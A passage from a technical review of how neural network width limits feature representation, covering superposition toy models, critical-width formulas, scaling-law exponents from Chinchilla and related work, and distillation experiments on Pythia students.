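A layer also has to compute new features, such as "a small village in France" from "France" and "small village". Computing them takes much more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit for networks that compute q such features, each from a pair of inputs and on only if both inputs are on. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

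A layer can store q outputs in a width of order log q if the number active at once is fixed. To compute them, the network's parameters must also encode the position of each output. There are q! possible arrangements, so this takes about q log q bits. A network with a fixed number of m × m layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter holds about m² bits, so its width m must be at least of order √(q log q). Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes the outputs with about √q log q neurons when at most two inputs are active. For a million outputs, again ignoring constants, storage takes about 14 dimensions and computation takes between 3,700 and 14,000.

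A network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m outputs. Doubling the width multiplies this limit by slightly less than four, roughly in line with the number of parameters, but squares the number of nearly orthogonal directions at a fixed overlap. If language models are limited by computation rather than by the number of directions, parameter count is probably a better measure of their size than width.

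The lower bound applies to a network design that can be set to compute any of the possible orders, and a single fixed function may need less. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that one layer with a width of roughly √n, apart from logarithmic factors, can make all of the roughly n²/2 pairwise combinations of n superposed features readable. In their construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and activates only when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair gives the output for that pair. For a version where each input has its own dimension, Shi and colleagues calculate a logarithmic factor of about 25 billion for a million features.

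It is less clear that training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe three experiments in which small networks with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network in Braun and colleagues (2025) had a lower loss than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that features were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the network's fixed embedding had added an unintended mixture of other features to each target. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

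Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the clean targets. Under squared error, it handled half of the 100 features and dropped the rest. Under a fourth-power loss, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all 100 with similar errors. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and the outputs were about 81% of their proper strength. The network had enough neurons to share among all the features in both cases, but training produced this solution only under the fourth-power loss.

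### Comparing two widths

Suppose that two layers of widths 1,024 and 4,096 each hold a million features with random directions, 20 of them active at a time. If the interference is roughly Gaussian, its typical size is 0.14 in the narrow layer and 0.07 in the wide one. With a threshold at ½, the narrow layer's readout would give about 170 false positives along with the 20 features that are present. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut this to about one false positive in every four inputs, but the readout would miss 1–2% of the features that are present. The wide layer's readout would make almost no errors with the threshold at ½. In this case the narrow layer need not leave out any features, and it differs from the wide layer just as the interference account describes.

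With 100 active features instead of 20, a readout with a threshold of 0.7 would falsely detect over 12,000 features in the narrow layer and about four in the wide layer. The narrow layer would then work better if it represented fewer features. Whether a small language model has room for its rare features therefore depends heavily on how many features are active at once, as well as on the total number.

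None of these bounds depends on how important a feature is, so they cannot predict which features a small model would lack. That depends on which features training favours. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, the trained model represents every feature only above a critical width.

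## Toy models of superposition: when rare features are dropped and when they are stored with interference

The limits in the previous section apply to the best possible arrangement of features, which training may not find. This is hard to check in language models because nobody has a list of their features. In a toy network, the experimenter invents the features, sets how often each one occurs and how much it matters, and then checks which ones the trained network represents.

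### The network of Elhage and colleagues

In the network of Elhage and colleagues, each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i, and the network reads the feature back along the same direction. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The bias b has one entry per feature, which can supply the feature's average value if the network doesn't represent it. For features it does represent, a slightly negative bias cancels small amounts of interference.

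Training minimises a weighted squared error, the average over inputs of

I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

The weight Iᵢ is what Elhage and colleagues call importance. Since it leaves out the feature's frequency, "loss weight" is a clearer name here.

After training, the length of wᵢ shows whether the network represents feature i. A length near zero means the network has dropped the feature. If the length is near one, the feature either has its own dimension, perpendicular to all the other directions, or overlaps with some of them.

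In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature had 0.7 times the loss weight of the one before. Without the ReLU, the network represented the top five features at every sparsity, like the linear network of Huang and colleagues. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them in overlapping directions. The less important features began to overlap before the most important ones did.

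The first features to overlap came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, like French and the village in the earlier example. When only one feature in a pair is active, it produces a negative reading for the other, which the ReLU sets to zero. Errors therefore occur only when both are active.

### How sparsity and loss weight determine the outcome

To separate the effects of sparsity and loss weight, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. The first feature had a loss weight of 1 and the second a loss weight, I, between 0.1 and 10. The network can drop one feature or store both in opposite directions.

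Suppose each feature is active with probability p. Dropping a feature with loss weight I adds a loss of I times its variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). If the features share the dimension, errors occur only when both are active. Each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6, so sharing adds a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. Comparing the two losses gives the following thresholds.

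| Loss weight of second feature | Sharing is best when p is below | Best arrangement above that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Drop the second feature |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | Drop the second feature |
| 1 | 0.57 | Drop either feature |
| 10 | 0.16 | Drop the first feature |

The trained networks showed the same three outcomes, with abrupt changes between them. This is because the best configuration switches to a very different one where the two have equal loss.

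A rarer feature is less beneficial to represent, but it also interferes less often, so sharing can remain the better choice however rare the second feature is, as in the French and village example. A low loss weight, by contrast, reduces the benefit of representing a feature but not the interference it causes.

However, this holds only while all the overlaps can be negative. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time. The directions formed a regular pentagon, in which neighbours have a positive overlap of about 0.31. When one feature became rarer, the others moved towards it. When it became rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs, probably because those four can avoid positive overlaps only if the fifth is absent. Keeping the fifth therefore adds error that depends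 on how common the other features are, while the benefit of keeping it shrinks as it becomes rarer.

### Dividing a layer's capacity

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a general rule for these outcomes. As in the previous section, a feature's capacity Cᵢ is the fraction of a dimension it gets, and the capacities add up to at most m. The best allocation depends on each feature's marginal gain, which is how much a little more capacity for that feature would reduce the loss. If two features each have a fraction of a dimension and one has a higher marginal gain, moving capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. At the optimum, all features with a fractional share therefore have the same marginal gain, λ. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal gain is still above λ at a capacity of 1, and nothing if its marginal gain is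 below λ even at a capacity of 0.

The rule requires only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that each permitted allocation can be produced by some set of directions. Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal gain changes as a feature gets more capacity. Fractional shares are worthwhile when returns diminish, but when returns increase, every feature gets a whole dimension or none. In the linear network of the ranked-list account, the gain per unit of capacity is constant and equals the feature's utility, so all the capacity goes to the m features with the highest utility.

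Scherlis and colleagues solved one case exactly. The target is a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, and the network has fewer neurons than there are terms. The vᵢ measure importance, and the features are independent and share one distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The solution depends on their kurtosis k, the average of x⁴, which is large for sparse features. For example, a feature that takes one of two opposite values with probability p, and is otherwise zero, has a kurtosis of 1/p. If k is 3 or less, the network represents only the top m features. If k is above 3, the capacities are

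Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3)

with negative results set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The total must equal m, which determines λ.

Suppose there are 30 features with importances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, each active about 5% of the time, so that k = 21. The table gives the capacities for networks with two and four neurons.

| Rank of feature | Capacity, two neurons | Capacity, four neurons |
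|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 17 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the number of neurons extends the list from 9 features to 17 and gives more capacity to every feature already on it. The wider network therefore differs from the narrow one in the ways proposed by both the ranked-list and interference accounts. The added features get very little capacity. Feature 10 goes from 0 to 0.08 of a dimension, while feature 2, which was already on the list, gains 0.45.

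### Weight decay and two regimes

Liu and colleagues trained Elhage and colleagues' network with many more features and gave each feature the same loss weight, so that a feature's importance depended only on its frequency. The frequency of feature i was proportional to 1/i^α. On average, one feature was active per input, and active features had values between 0 and 2.

Liu and colleagues varied weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. They also tried negative values, which pulled the length of each feature's direction towards one. In networks with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, strong decay led the network to represent about as many features as it had dimensions. With little or negative decay, all 1,000 features had directions with lengths near one. They call the first outcome weak superposition and the second strong superposition.

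Two networks of the same width trained on the same data could therefore differ in whether they drop most of the features or represent them all. Weight decay, not a lack of room, caused the omissions in the weak regime. At the strongest weight decay and the peak learning rate, a direction loses about 1% of its length per step, or half in about 70 steps, unless training restores it. Training can't restore a rare feature's direction until the feature next occurs. This resembles the retention account, except that the feature is erased by weight decay rather than by updates from frequent content.

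In the weak regime, the loss is approximately the total frequency of the omitted features. If the network represents the r most frequent features perfectly and outputs zero for the others, the loss is

L = (4/3) × (pᵣ₊₁ + pᵣ₊₂ + … + pₙ)

where 4/3 is the average square of an active feature's value. This is the same sum over the tail of a list as in the quantization model. With r = m and α above 1, it falls as 1/m^(α−1). The measured losses were slightly higher, because the networks did not represent exactly the most frequent features.

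In the weak regime at α = 1, which is close to the value for words, each doubling of the width removes the same amount of loss, so the loss does not follow a power law. With 1,000 features, that amount is about 10% of the loss of a network that represents nothing. Exponential and linear frequency distributions did not give power laws in this regime either.

In the strong regime, no features are missing and the loss comes from interference. The squared error is proportional to the squared overlap, which averages about 1/m, close to the Welch bound. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to 1/m. This scaling does not depend much on how feature frequencies vary with rank. In networks with 10,240 features, the fitted exponents were 1.01 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 for a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 for a linear decline. At equal width, networks with stronger superposition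 also had lower losses.

If α = 1.5, the loss falls with width m as 1/m^0.5 in the weak regime and 1/m in the strong one. Doubling the width reduces the loss to 71% of its original value in the weak regime and 50% in the strong one. Making the network 16 times as wide reduces it to 25% and about 6%, respectively.

### The ranking within the strong regime

In the strong regime, networks represent every feature, but not equally well. Liu and colleagues found that about the m²/2 most frequent features, which they call strongly represented, had vectors slightly longer than 1 and overlaps close to the Welch bound. The rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. In some networks, the mean squared overlap among the rare features was near 1 and hardly fell as the width increased.

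The number m²/2 is close to the maximum size of an equiangular set. Applied to two typical model widths, it gives the following.

| Width m | Strongly represented features, m²/2 | Typical overlap, 1/√m |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 295,000 | 0.036 |
| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 0.016 |

On these figures, the narrower model would represent the millionth most frequent feature weakly, and the wider model would represent it strongly. The feature would have a direction in both, but its readings would be much noisier in the narrower model. This is a large extrapolation, because the toy networks had at most 10,240 features, and any network wider than about 143 dimensions had room to represent all of them strongly.

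The same division explains the two parts of an empirical rule for the strong regime. If the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α_m), then

α_m ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

The strongly represented features contribute a loss proportional to 1/m. If the errors on the remaining features do not shrink with width, those features contribute a loss equal to their total frequency. This total, summed over features beyond rank m²/2, falls as 1/m^(2(α−1)) because the number of strongly represented features grows with the square of the width. The two exponents are equal at α = 1.5. When α is larger, the total frequency of the remaining features falls faster than 1/m.

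The rule uses the larger exponent, which is odd because the slower-falling term in a sum of two power laws eventually dominates, and that would give the smaller exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that, for large α, training concentrates on the most frequent features, so rare features dominate the remaining loss. They describe the rule as an observation and cannot predict exactly where the change occurs.

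The short feature list may also matter when α is below 1.5. With 1,000 features, every network wider than 45 has room to represent them all strongly, so it need not represent the tail badly. Liu and colleagues trained networks with widths of 50 to 150, so all of them had enough room. The exponent remained near 1 for α below 1.5 and was somewhat less than 2(α − 1) above it. These experiments don't show whether the 1/m law would hold with a feature list much longer than m²/2.

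### A critical width

Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of network without weight decay and gave all features the same frequency and loss weight. Narrow networks still dropped some features. The main experiment used n = 10,000 features, with an average of E = 50 active at once. At small widths the features split into two groups, one with directions close to zero and one with directions of substantial length, which they call partial representation. As the width increased, the first group shrank until every feature had a direction, which is full representation. The width at which this happens is the *critical width*, m*.

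The transition comes from a balance between two costs. If p = E/n is the probability that a feature is active, dropping the feature costs about

(4/3)p

at any width. If the network represents all n features, interference costs each of them about

(2/3)p × (E/m) ln(n/E)

The factor E/m reflects the variance of the interference. The logarithm arises because the readout needs a negative bias to keep inactive features at zero. When features are rarer, more of them are inactive, so the bias has to be more negative. The bias also lowers the readings of active features, which adds to the error.

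The two costs are equal at m = ½E ln(n/E). However, representing one more feature also adds interference to all the others, which doubles the true cost of including it. The critical width is therefore

m* ≈ E ln(n/E)

For n = 10,000 and E = 50, this is 50 × ln 200, or about 265. Without the effect on other features, it would be 132. In the trained networks, Guo and colleagues treat widths of 350 and above as fully representing the features. The formula is a limit for very large networks with very sparse features, so this gap is not surprising. The factor multiplying E also depends on how much the features vary in strength when they are active.

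Below the critical width, the same approximation predicts that the number of represented features is proportional to the width. Elhage and colleagues had found that, with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned. The predictions for n = 10,000 and E = 50 are as follows.

| Width | Features represented | Loss relative to dropping all features |
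|---|---|---|
| 66 | 2,500 | 88% |
| 132 | 5,000 | 75% |
| 265 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 530 | 10,000 | 25% |
| 1,060 | 10,000 | 13% |

Up to a width of 265, the error on each represented feature stays at half the error from dropping it, so the loss falls only because more features are represented. Beyond 265, every feature is represented, and extra width reduces the overlap between them. The trained networks followed this pattern only roughly. For example, the number of features per dimension peaked near the transition instead of staying constant below it. The loss curve did change as expected, falling slowly at first and then approximately as 1/m.

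The formula also helps explain why Liu and colleagues needed weight decay to make their networks drop features. With E = 1 and 1,000 features, it gives a critical width of about 7, and their narrowest network for that number of features had a width of 10. The formula assumes equal frequencies and a much larger E, so this width is only a rough estimate, but their networks were probably wide enough to represent every feature.

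### Rare features enter last

When Guo and colleagues gave the features different frequencies, the narrow networks tended to represent the common ones. As the width increased, the networks added features roughly from most to least common. The critical width also rose as the frequencies became more unequal.

Their expression for the loss on a single feature shows why. One part is the error when the feature is active, which is proportional to the feature's frequency. The other part comes from false readings when the feature is absent. A rare feature is absent nearly all the time, so at a given bias it produces about as many false readings as a common one, but storing it reduces the loss much less because it is seldom active. In the earlier network with two features and one dimension, a rare feature did not have this disadvantage because the overlap was negative and caused no false readings.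 With thousands of overlapping directions, many overlaps must be positive.

Above the critical width, unequal frequencies also gave common features a larger share of the dimensions and less interference, in agreement with Liu and colleagues. However, Guo and colleagues found shorter directions for common features, while Liu and colleagues found longer ones. Liu and colleagues used an extra training term that pulled the lengths towards one, which may account for the difference. The length of a feature's direction is therefore a poor measure of how well a network represents the feature, unless the length is near zero.

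The division between represented and dropped features is also not always sharp. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, it remained clear as long as frequency fell no faster than about 1/rank. When they made frequency proportional to 1/rank², the lengths of the feature vectors varied continuously with rank even in narrow networks, leaving no natural cut-off between represented and dropped features. Zipf's law for words is close to 1/rank, near the edge of the range in which the division is clear. If the features of language have similar frequencies, a small model might represent many features weakly, and the number counted as represented would depend on an arbitrary cut-off.

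### How the two accounts fit together

The ranked-list and interference accounts can describe the same network at different widths. Below the critical width, a wider network represents more features, adding the rarest last. Above it, networks of different widths represent the same features, but wider ones store them with less overlap. In both cases, importance determines which features a narrow network drops or stores with the most interference.

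The number of features active at once largely determines which case applies to a given pair of models. The total number of features matters much less, because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. The table assumes a million equally frequent features.

| Features active at once | Critical width | Width 768 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 220 | Full | Full |
| 200 | 1,700 | Partial | Full |
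| 1,000 | 6,900 | Partial | Partial |

In the first row, the village feature from the beginning would be present in both models but noisier in the narrow one. In the second, the narrow model might lack it. In the third, the wide model would represent more features than the narrow one, but the village feature might be too rare for either to represent. Increasing the total to ten million features would raise the middle critical width only from about 1,700 to 2,200.

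Without a value of E for language models, the formula cannot show which row is realistic. The indirect evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues found signs of strong superposition in the output layers of real models, where every token has a direction. In an experiment cited by Guo and colleagues, Sarkar and Deka trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a critical width given by a formula of the same form, the networks' loss stopped improving at a level that Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features.

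### Correlated features

Most of these calculations assume that features occur independently, which is optimistic for related features such as French and a French village.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on data in which some features always occurred together. When the networks had enough dimensions, they gave these features perpendicular directions, even if each overlapped with unrelated features. With fewer dimensions, they placed the directions side by side, so that the presence of one feature strengthened the readout of the other. With fewer still, they merged a correlated pair a and b into a single direction for their sum and lost the difference between them. Features that never occurred together tended to share a dimension in opposite directions, since they could not interfere with each other.

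A small model might also merge features, using one direction for several villages in the same region instead of dropping the village or storing it with random interference. A probe for the village would then do better than chance but would confuse it with its neighbours, which neither dropping nor random interference predicts. A larger model would improve by splitting the shared feature.

Guo and colleagues tested a simpler kind of correlation, in which the number of active features varied more between inputs than it would by chance, but no particular features tended to be active together. More variation raised the critical width, because inputs with many active features cause disproportionate interference. They expect different behaviour when the correlations are very strong. In the extreme case, where all features are active together, one direction is enough to signal them all.

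### Squared error and next-token prediction

A toy network reconstructs its input, and its loss depends on the square of each error. A language model predicts a token, and its loss depends on the probability it gives the correct one, so an error in a feature affects the loss only if it changes that probability. The experiments on computing with superposed features showed that changing the loss from squared error to the fourth power of the error can be enough to make a network keep features it would otherwise drop.

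Liu and colleagues argue that the 1/m law should still hold for next-token prediction. They consider a hidden state that points exactly along the direction of the correct token, so each other token gets a score proportional to its overlap with that direction. When the overlaps are small, the loss can be expanded in powers of them. They argue that the first-order terms depend on correlations in the data and not on the width, so width first affects the loss through the squared overlaps, which average about 1/m. The argument leaves out errors in computing the hidden state, and it applies to tokens, not to more abstract features such as the topic of a text.

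Dropping a feature may also raise the loss more in next-token prediction than in the toy networks. A token whose output direction is zero gets a score of zero in every context, so the model cannot give it a negative score where it does not belong. Liu and colleagues suggest that this favours giving even an unimportant token a direction that overlaps negatively with others. If so, language models could represent every token without the negative weight decay that produced strong superposition most reliably in the toy networks. This argument depends on every token having a score at the output layer, whether or not the token is useful. Features inside the network have no such score, so the argument need not apply to them.

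## What loss measurements across model sizes show

The toy networks don't show whether small language models drop rare features or crowd them together, because nobody has a reliable count of how many features are active at once in a real model. Researchers know the loss, width, depth and training data of hundreds of language models. These measurements show how much worse small models perform and how the gap changes with size, but inferring particular features from them is much harder.

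### Could a small model catch up with unlimited data?

Huang and colleagues argue that small models do worse than large ones partly because of their size, and not only because they have seen too little text. They compare a small model trained on unlimited data with a large compute-optimal model, one whose size and amount of training data gave the lowest loss for the computation spent. If the small model still has the higher loss, part of the large model's advantage must come from its size.

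They support this with two exponents. The loss of compute-optimal models falls as N^−0.34, and the loss with unlimited data falls as N^−α, with α ≈ 0.46. The 0.46 looks like a mistake. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the standard scaling law to more than 400 models and found α ≈ 0.34. In their paper, 0.46 is the exponent for how quickly the best model size grows with compute. Under the standard law, compute-optimal loss and unlimited-data loss must fall with the same exponent. A larger α would actually help the small model, since its loss with unlimited data would fall faster with size than the loss it has to match.

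The conclusion survives the correction. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget fixes the product of N and D. Making the model 1% larger lowers the size term A/N^α by α percent, and the matching cut in data raises the data term B/D^β by β percent. At the optimum these changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The compute-optimal model's loss above the floor L₀ is therefore (1 + α/β)A/N^α. Unlimited data would reduce this to A/N^α. A small model can match a compute-optimal large one only if the large one is less than

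(1 + α/β)^(1/α)

times its size. This limit is a fresh calculation from published exponents, not a result that Huang and colleagues give, and it extrapolates the law far beyond any real training run.

| Source of the exponents | α | β | Largest ratio a small model could make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original fit | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 10.1 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, re-estimate | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 6.8 |
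| Values quoted by Huang and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.51 | 4.0 |

The re-estimate is probably the best of the three. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the law again. They found that the original fit was poor because the fitting procedure stopped too early. The original fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla, their own 70-billion-parameter model. The new fit implies about 20. Moving either exponent by one standard error keeps the limit between 6.3 and 7.4.

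Well before the limit, a small model needs a very large amount of compute to match a compute-optimal larger one. The next table shows this case, calculated with the same formulas.

| Times smaller than the large model | Tokens needed, original fit | Tokens needed, re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 times as many | 2.5 times as many |
| 4 | 12 times | 18 times |
| 6 | 70 times | 700 times |
| 8 | 1,000 times | Cannot catch up |
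| 12 | Cannot catch up | Cannot catch up |

The comparison also favours the small model, because the large one is trained only on its compute-optimal amount of data. If both had unlimited data, the small model would never match the large one's loss.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the standard law extrapolates on the same set of models by fitting it to runs that used less compute and predicting the losses of runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

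The additive form may also be wrong. The runs of Xu and colleagues fit better with a joint limit on parameters and data. On a second set of runs, which another group had trained, the typical error in the loss was 0.040 for the additive law, 0.024 for the quanta formula and 0.008 for Xu and colleagues' own version. *Skaling* (2026) also compares the additive law with one that couples size and data. On one large grid of models, the coupled law had about half the error within the fitted range and a third of the error when predicting larger models, but it was hardly better on the farthest extrapolation.

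Coupling makes the limit tighter. Repeating the calculation with the quanta formula that Xu and colleagues tested, the compute-optimal balance is

B/D^(1/(1+α)) = (1 + α)A/N

and the largest ratio a small model could make up is 2 + α. For any α below 1, that is less than a factor of three. The runs behind the formula were small and repeated their data, so it is a stretch to apply it to a single pass over unlimited text. The limit could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10.

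Each of these formulas includes some loss that remains however much data the model sees, so fitting them cannot show whether the model lacks capacity or fails to retain what it learns.

### Overlap and loss in four model families

Liu and colleagues tested the 1/m prediction from their toy networks on OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, four families of publicly available models that range from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features. A model's output matrix has one row of m numbers for each token, and the token's score is the dot product of that row with the final hidden state, so the rows can serve as feature directions.

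No row in any of the models had a length near zero, so every token had a direction. Liu and colleagues then scaled the rows to length one and computed the overlap of every pair. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, but the researchers did not fit a line because the points were too noisy.

They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^(α_m) + constant

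with one C and one α_m for all the models, and a separate constant for each combination of family and text collection. The result was α_m = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 that they expect from interference. As a check, they worked out the exponent for the Chinchilla models from published figures and got 0.88 ± 0.06.

The overlaps are only weak evidence that interference causes the scaling law. Random directions would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the result mainly rules out heavy clustering of the rows. The result also may not extend to features inside the network, which have no score at the output.

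Tokens are also an easy case. By the m²/2 rule from the toy networks, a layer of width 768 can strongly represent about 295,000 features, several times a typical vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If the model also represents millions of more abstract features, such as the village, the rarest of them could be well past that limit even though every token fits.

Another problem with the width exponent is that developers rarely change width alone. In the Chinchilla models, the parameter count grows as m^2.52. It would grow roughly as m² if only width changed, so the wider models must also be deeper. If loss depended only on the parameter count, with an exponent of 0.35, it would fall as m^−0.88 in these models. The width exponent for Chinchilla is therefore the ordinary scaling exponent expressed in terms of width, and any theory that explains one explains the other. For example, the quantization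 model explains both if the frequency of the kth quantum falls as 1/k^1.35.

Liu and colleagues measured token frequencies with four tokenizers on four text collections and found that frequency falls roughly as 1/rank. The toy networks that dropped rare features did not produce a power law with that distribution. This answers the objection only if tokens are the features that matter. Quanta, whose frequencies nobody has measured directly, could be distributed differently.

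A 1/m law can also arise in other ways. Liu and colleagues mention a theory that doesn't involve features, in which many parts of a network do the same task with independent errors and a wider network averages over more of these parts.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) compares wide networks with groups of narrow networks whose outputs are averaged. Part of a network's output depends on its random starting weights, and the variance of that part falls as 1/width. Averaging several networks removes this variation, but the groups of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. Narrow networks therefore also make errors that are consistent across random starting weights.

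The same work found that early in training, wide networks of different widths had identical loss curves and agreed on individual test examples. On harder problems, including language modelling, they diverged as training went on. The ranked-list account predicts this if all the networks learn the same common features first and the narrower ones run out of room sooner. The interference account also fits, since crosstalk may matter little until the large errors are gone.

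### Narrowing a model without changing its depth

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, varied width alone. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. The teacher was the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which has a width of 1,024. The teacher and all five students had 24 layers. The table shows how far each student's probabilities remained from the teacher's after 30,000 training steps, measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

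| Width of student | Parameters | Remaining difference (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 0.586 |

With depth held constant, wider students came closer to the teacher. Sarkar and Deka attribute the differences to features that the narrow students had no room for. To predict how many features a student would lose, they trained sparse autoencoders on the teacher. In the middle layer they counted 28,665 features, of which about 218 were active at once. By their formula, holding all of these features takes a width of 218 × ln(28,665/218), or about 1,065. The formula is equivalent to the critical width of Guo and colleagues. A student of width 128 should keep the 3,446 most important features and drop the other 25,219.

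This explanation doesn't account for the last row of the table. A student with the teacher's width and depth could in principle copy it exactly, so its remaining loss of 0.586 nats can't come from a lack of capacity. Sarkar and Deka treat this loss as a baseline that is the same at every width, but incomplete training seems a more likely cause. Each student trained on about 490 million tokens, which is 27 per parameter for the narrowest and 1.2 for the widest. Another 10,000 steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by only 2.8%, but longer training would probably have helped the widest much more. If so, the experiment understates the benefit of width.

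With the baseline and a scaling constant added, the predictions fit the five results closely (R² = 0.993). But this test is easy to pass, because the fit has two adjustable constants and only five points, which lie on a smooth curve. A plain power law that involves no features fits slightly better (R² = 0.998), and its floor is 0.13 nats, far below the supposed baseline.

The count of active features could fill in the number missing from the critical-width formula, but it is unreliable. For an earlier layer, a table in the paper gives 235 active features, while the text gives about 7,400. With the larger number, the formula gives a critical width of over 10,000 instead of 1,147.

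Sarkar and Deka did not check which individual features the students lacked. Broad properties such as "the text is in French" remained readable even at a width of 128, and they infer that the loss comes from thousands of finer features. But narrower students would also do worse if they kept every feature with more interference, so the table alone is not evidence that they drop features rather than crowd them together.

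### A bottleneck at the output

A narrow model's output layer can also limit its predictions. At a width of 768, the scores of all fifty thousand tokens depend on the same 768 numbers, so across contexts they can vary in at most 768 independent ways. If predicting real text accurately requires more than that, the model can't give the right probabilities in every context. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns scores into probabilities.

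Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, use the softmax bottleneck to explain saturation, in which a small model's performance drops late in training and then levels off. They found that models with fewer than about 1,000 hidden dimensions tend to develop degenerate representations late in pretraining, which hurts their performance.

This complicates the catch-up calculation, which assumes that more data always lowers the loss. If long training can harm a small model, the real limit may be tighter than the calculated one. It also makes it harder to infer from a model's loss which features it represents. A small model might represent the village well in its middle layers and still be unable to raise the probability of the village's name without also raising the probabilities of other tokens where they don't belong. Its loss on texts about the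 village would then be high even though the feature is present and readable. Several of the smallest models that Liu and colleagues measured are narrower than 1,000, so this effect may account for some of the steep improvement at the low end of their curve.

### What extra layers contribute

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to separate depth from width statistically. They gave each its own term in the scaling law, with ℓ for the number of layers:

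L = L₀ + c_m/m^(α_m) + c_ℓ/ℓ^(α_ℓ) + c_D/D^(α_D)

Fitting this to about 200 of the Chinchilla results gave a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 and a much less certain depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. The width exponent stays near 1 when depth has its own term, which partly answers the objection that width and depth grow together.

To find out what the extra layers do, they measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, 99.6% of tokens received small updates of similar size throughout the middle layers. Most of the exceptions they examined were the first token of a document. In deeper models, each update was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions. If later layers built more abstract features out of earlier ones, simple inputs should be finished early, and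 deeper models should add new stages at the end. They conclude from these measurements and from experiments with toy networks that most layers do similar work with different errors, and that adding layers averages the errors out.

On this view, a deeper model represents the same things more accurately, much as a wider one does on the interference account. However, the measurements average over all tokens, so they would look the same if a few layers in a deep model computed something needed for only one token in a million. The explanation is also disputed. According to *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), it does not account for the similarity between layers, and a rival theory based on a simplified, linear form of attention links the depth law to a power law in the data.

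Combining these results, Liu and Gore (2026) propose in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the loss always falls as 1/m with width m, 1/ℓ with depth ℓ and 1/D^(1/3) with data D, and that the type of text affects only the coefficients. Because the parameter count is about 12m²ℓ, a model of a given size has the best shape when the loss due to width is twice the loss due to depth. In a compute-optimal model, the losses due to limited data, width and depth then have the ratio 3:2:1. Features that are missing or crowded for lack of width would therefore account for only a third of the loss above the floor. With both exponents at one third, the catch-up limit is exactly 8.

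The evidence for fixed exponents is suggestive at best. Liu and Gore set the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients, although they note that fits with free exponents also work well. They say Pythia covers too narrow a range of sizes to be conclusive about width and depth. In Farseer, another family they used, width is always proportional to depth, so it can't be used to separate their effects. The ratio of width to depth also has little effect on loss near the optimum, which makes the separate effects hard to fit. For Chinchilla, they calculate that any ratio between about 20 and 180 adds less than 5% to the loss above the floor.

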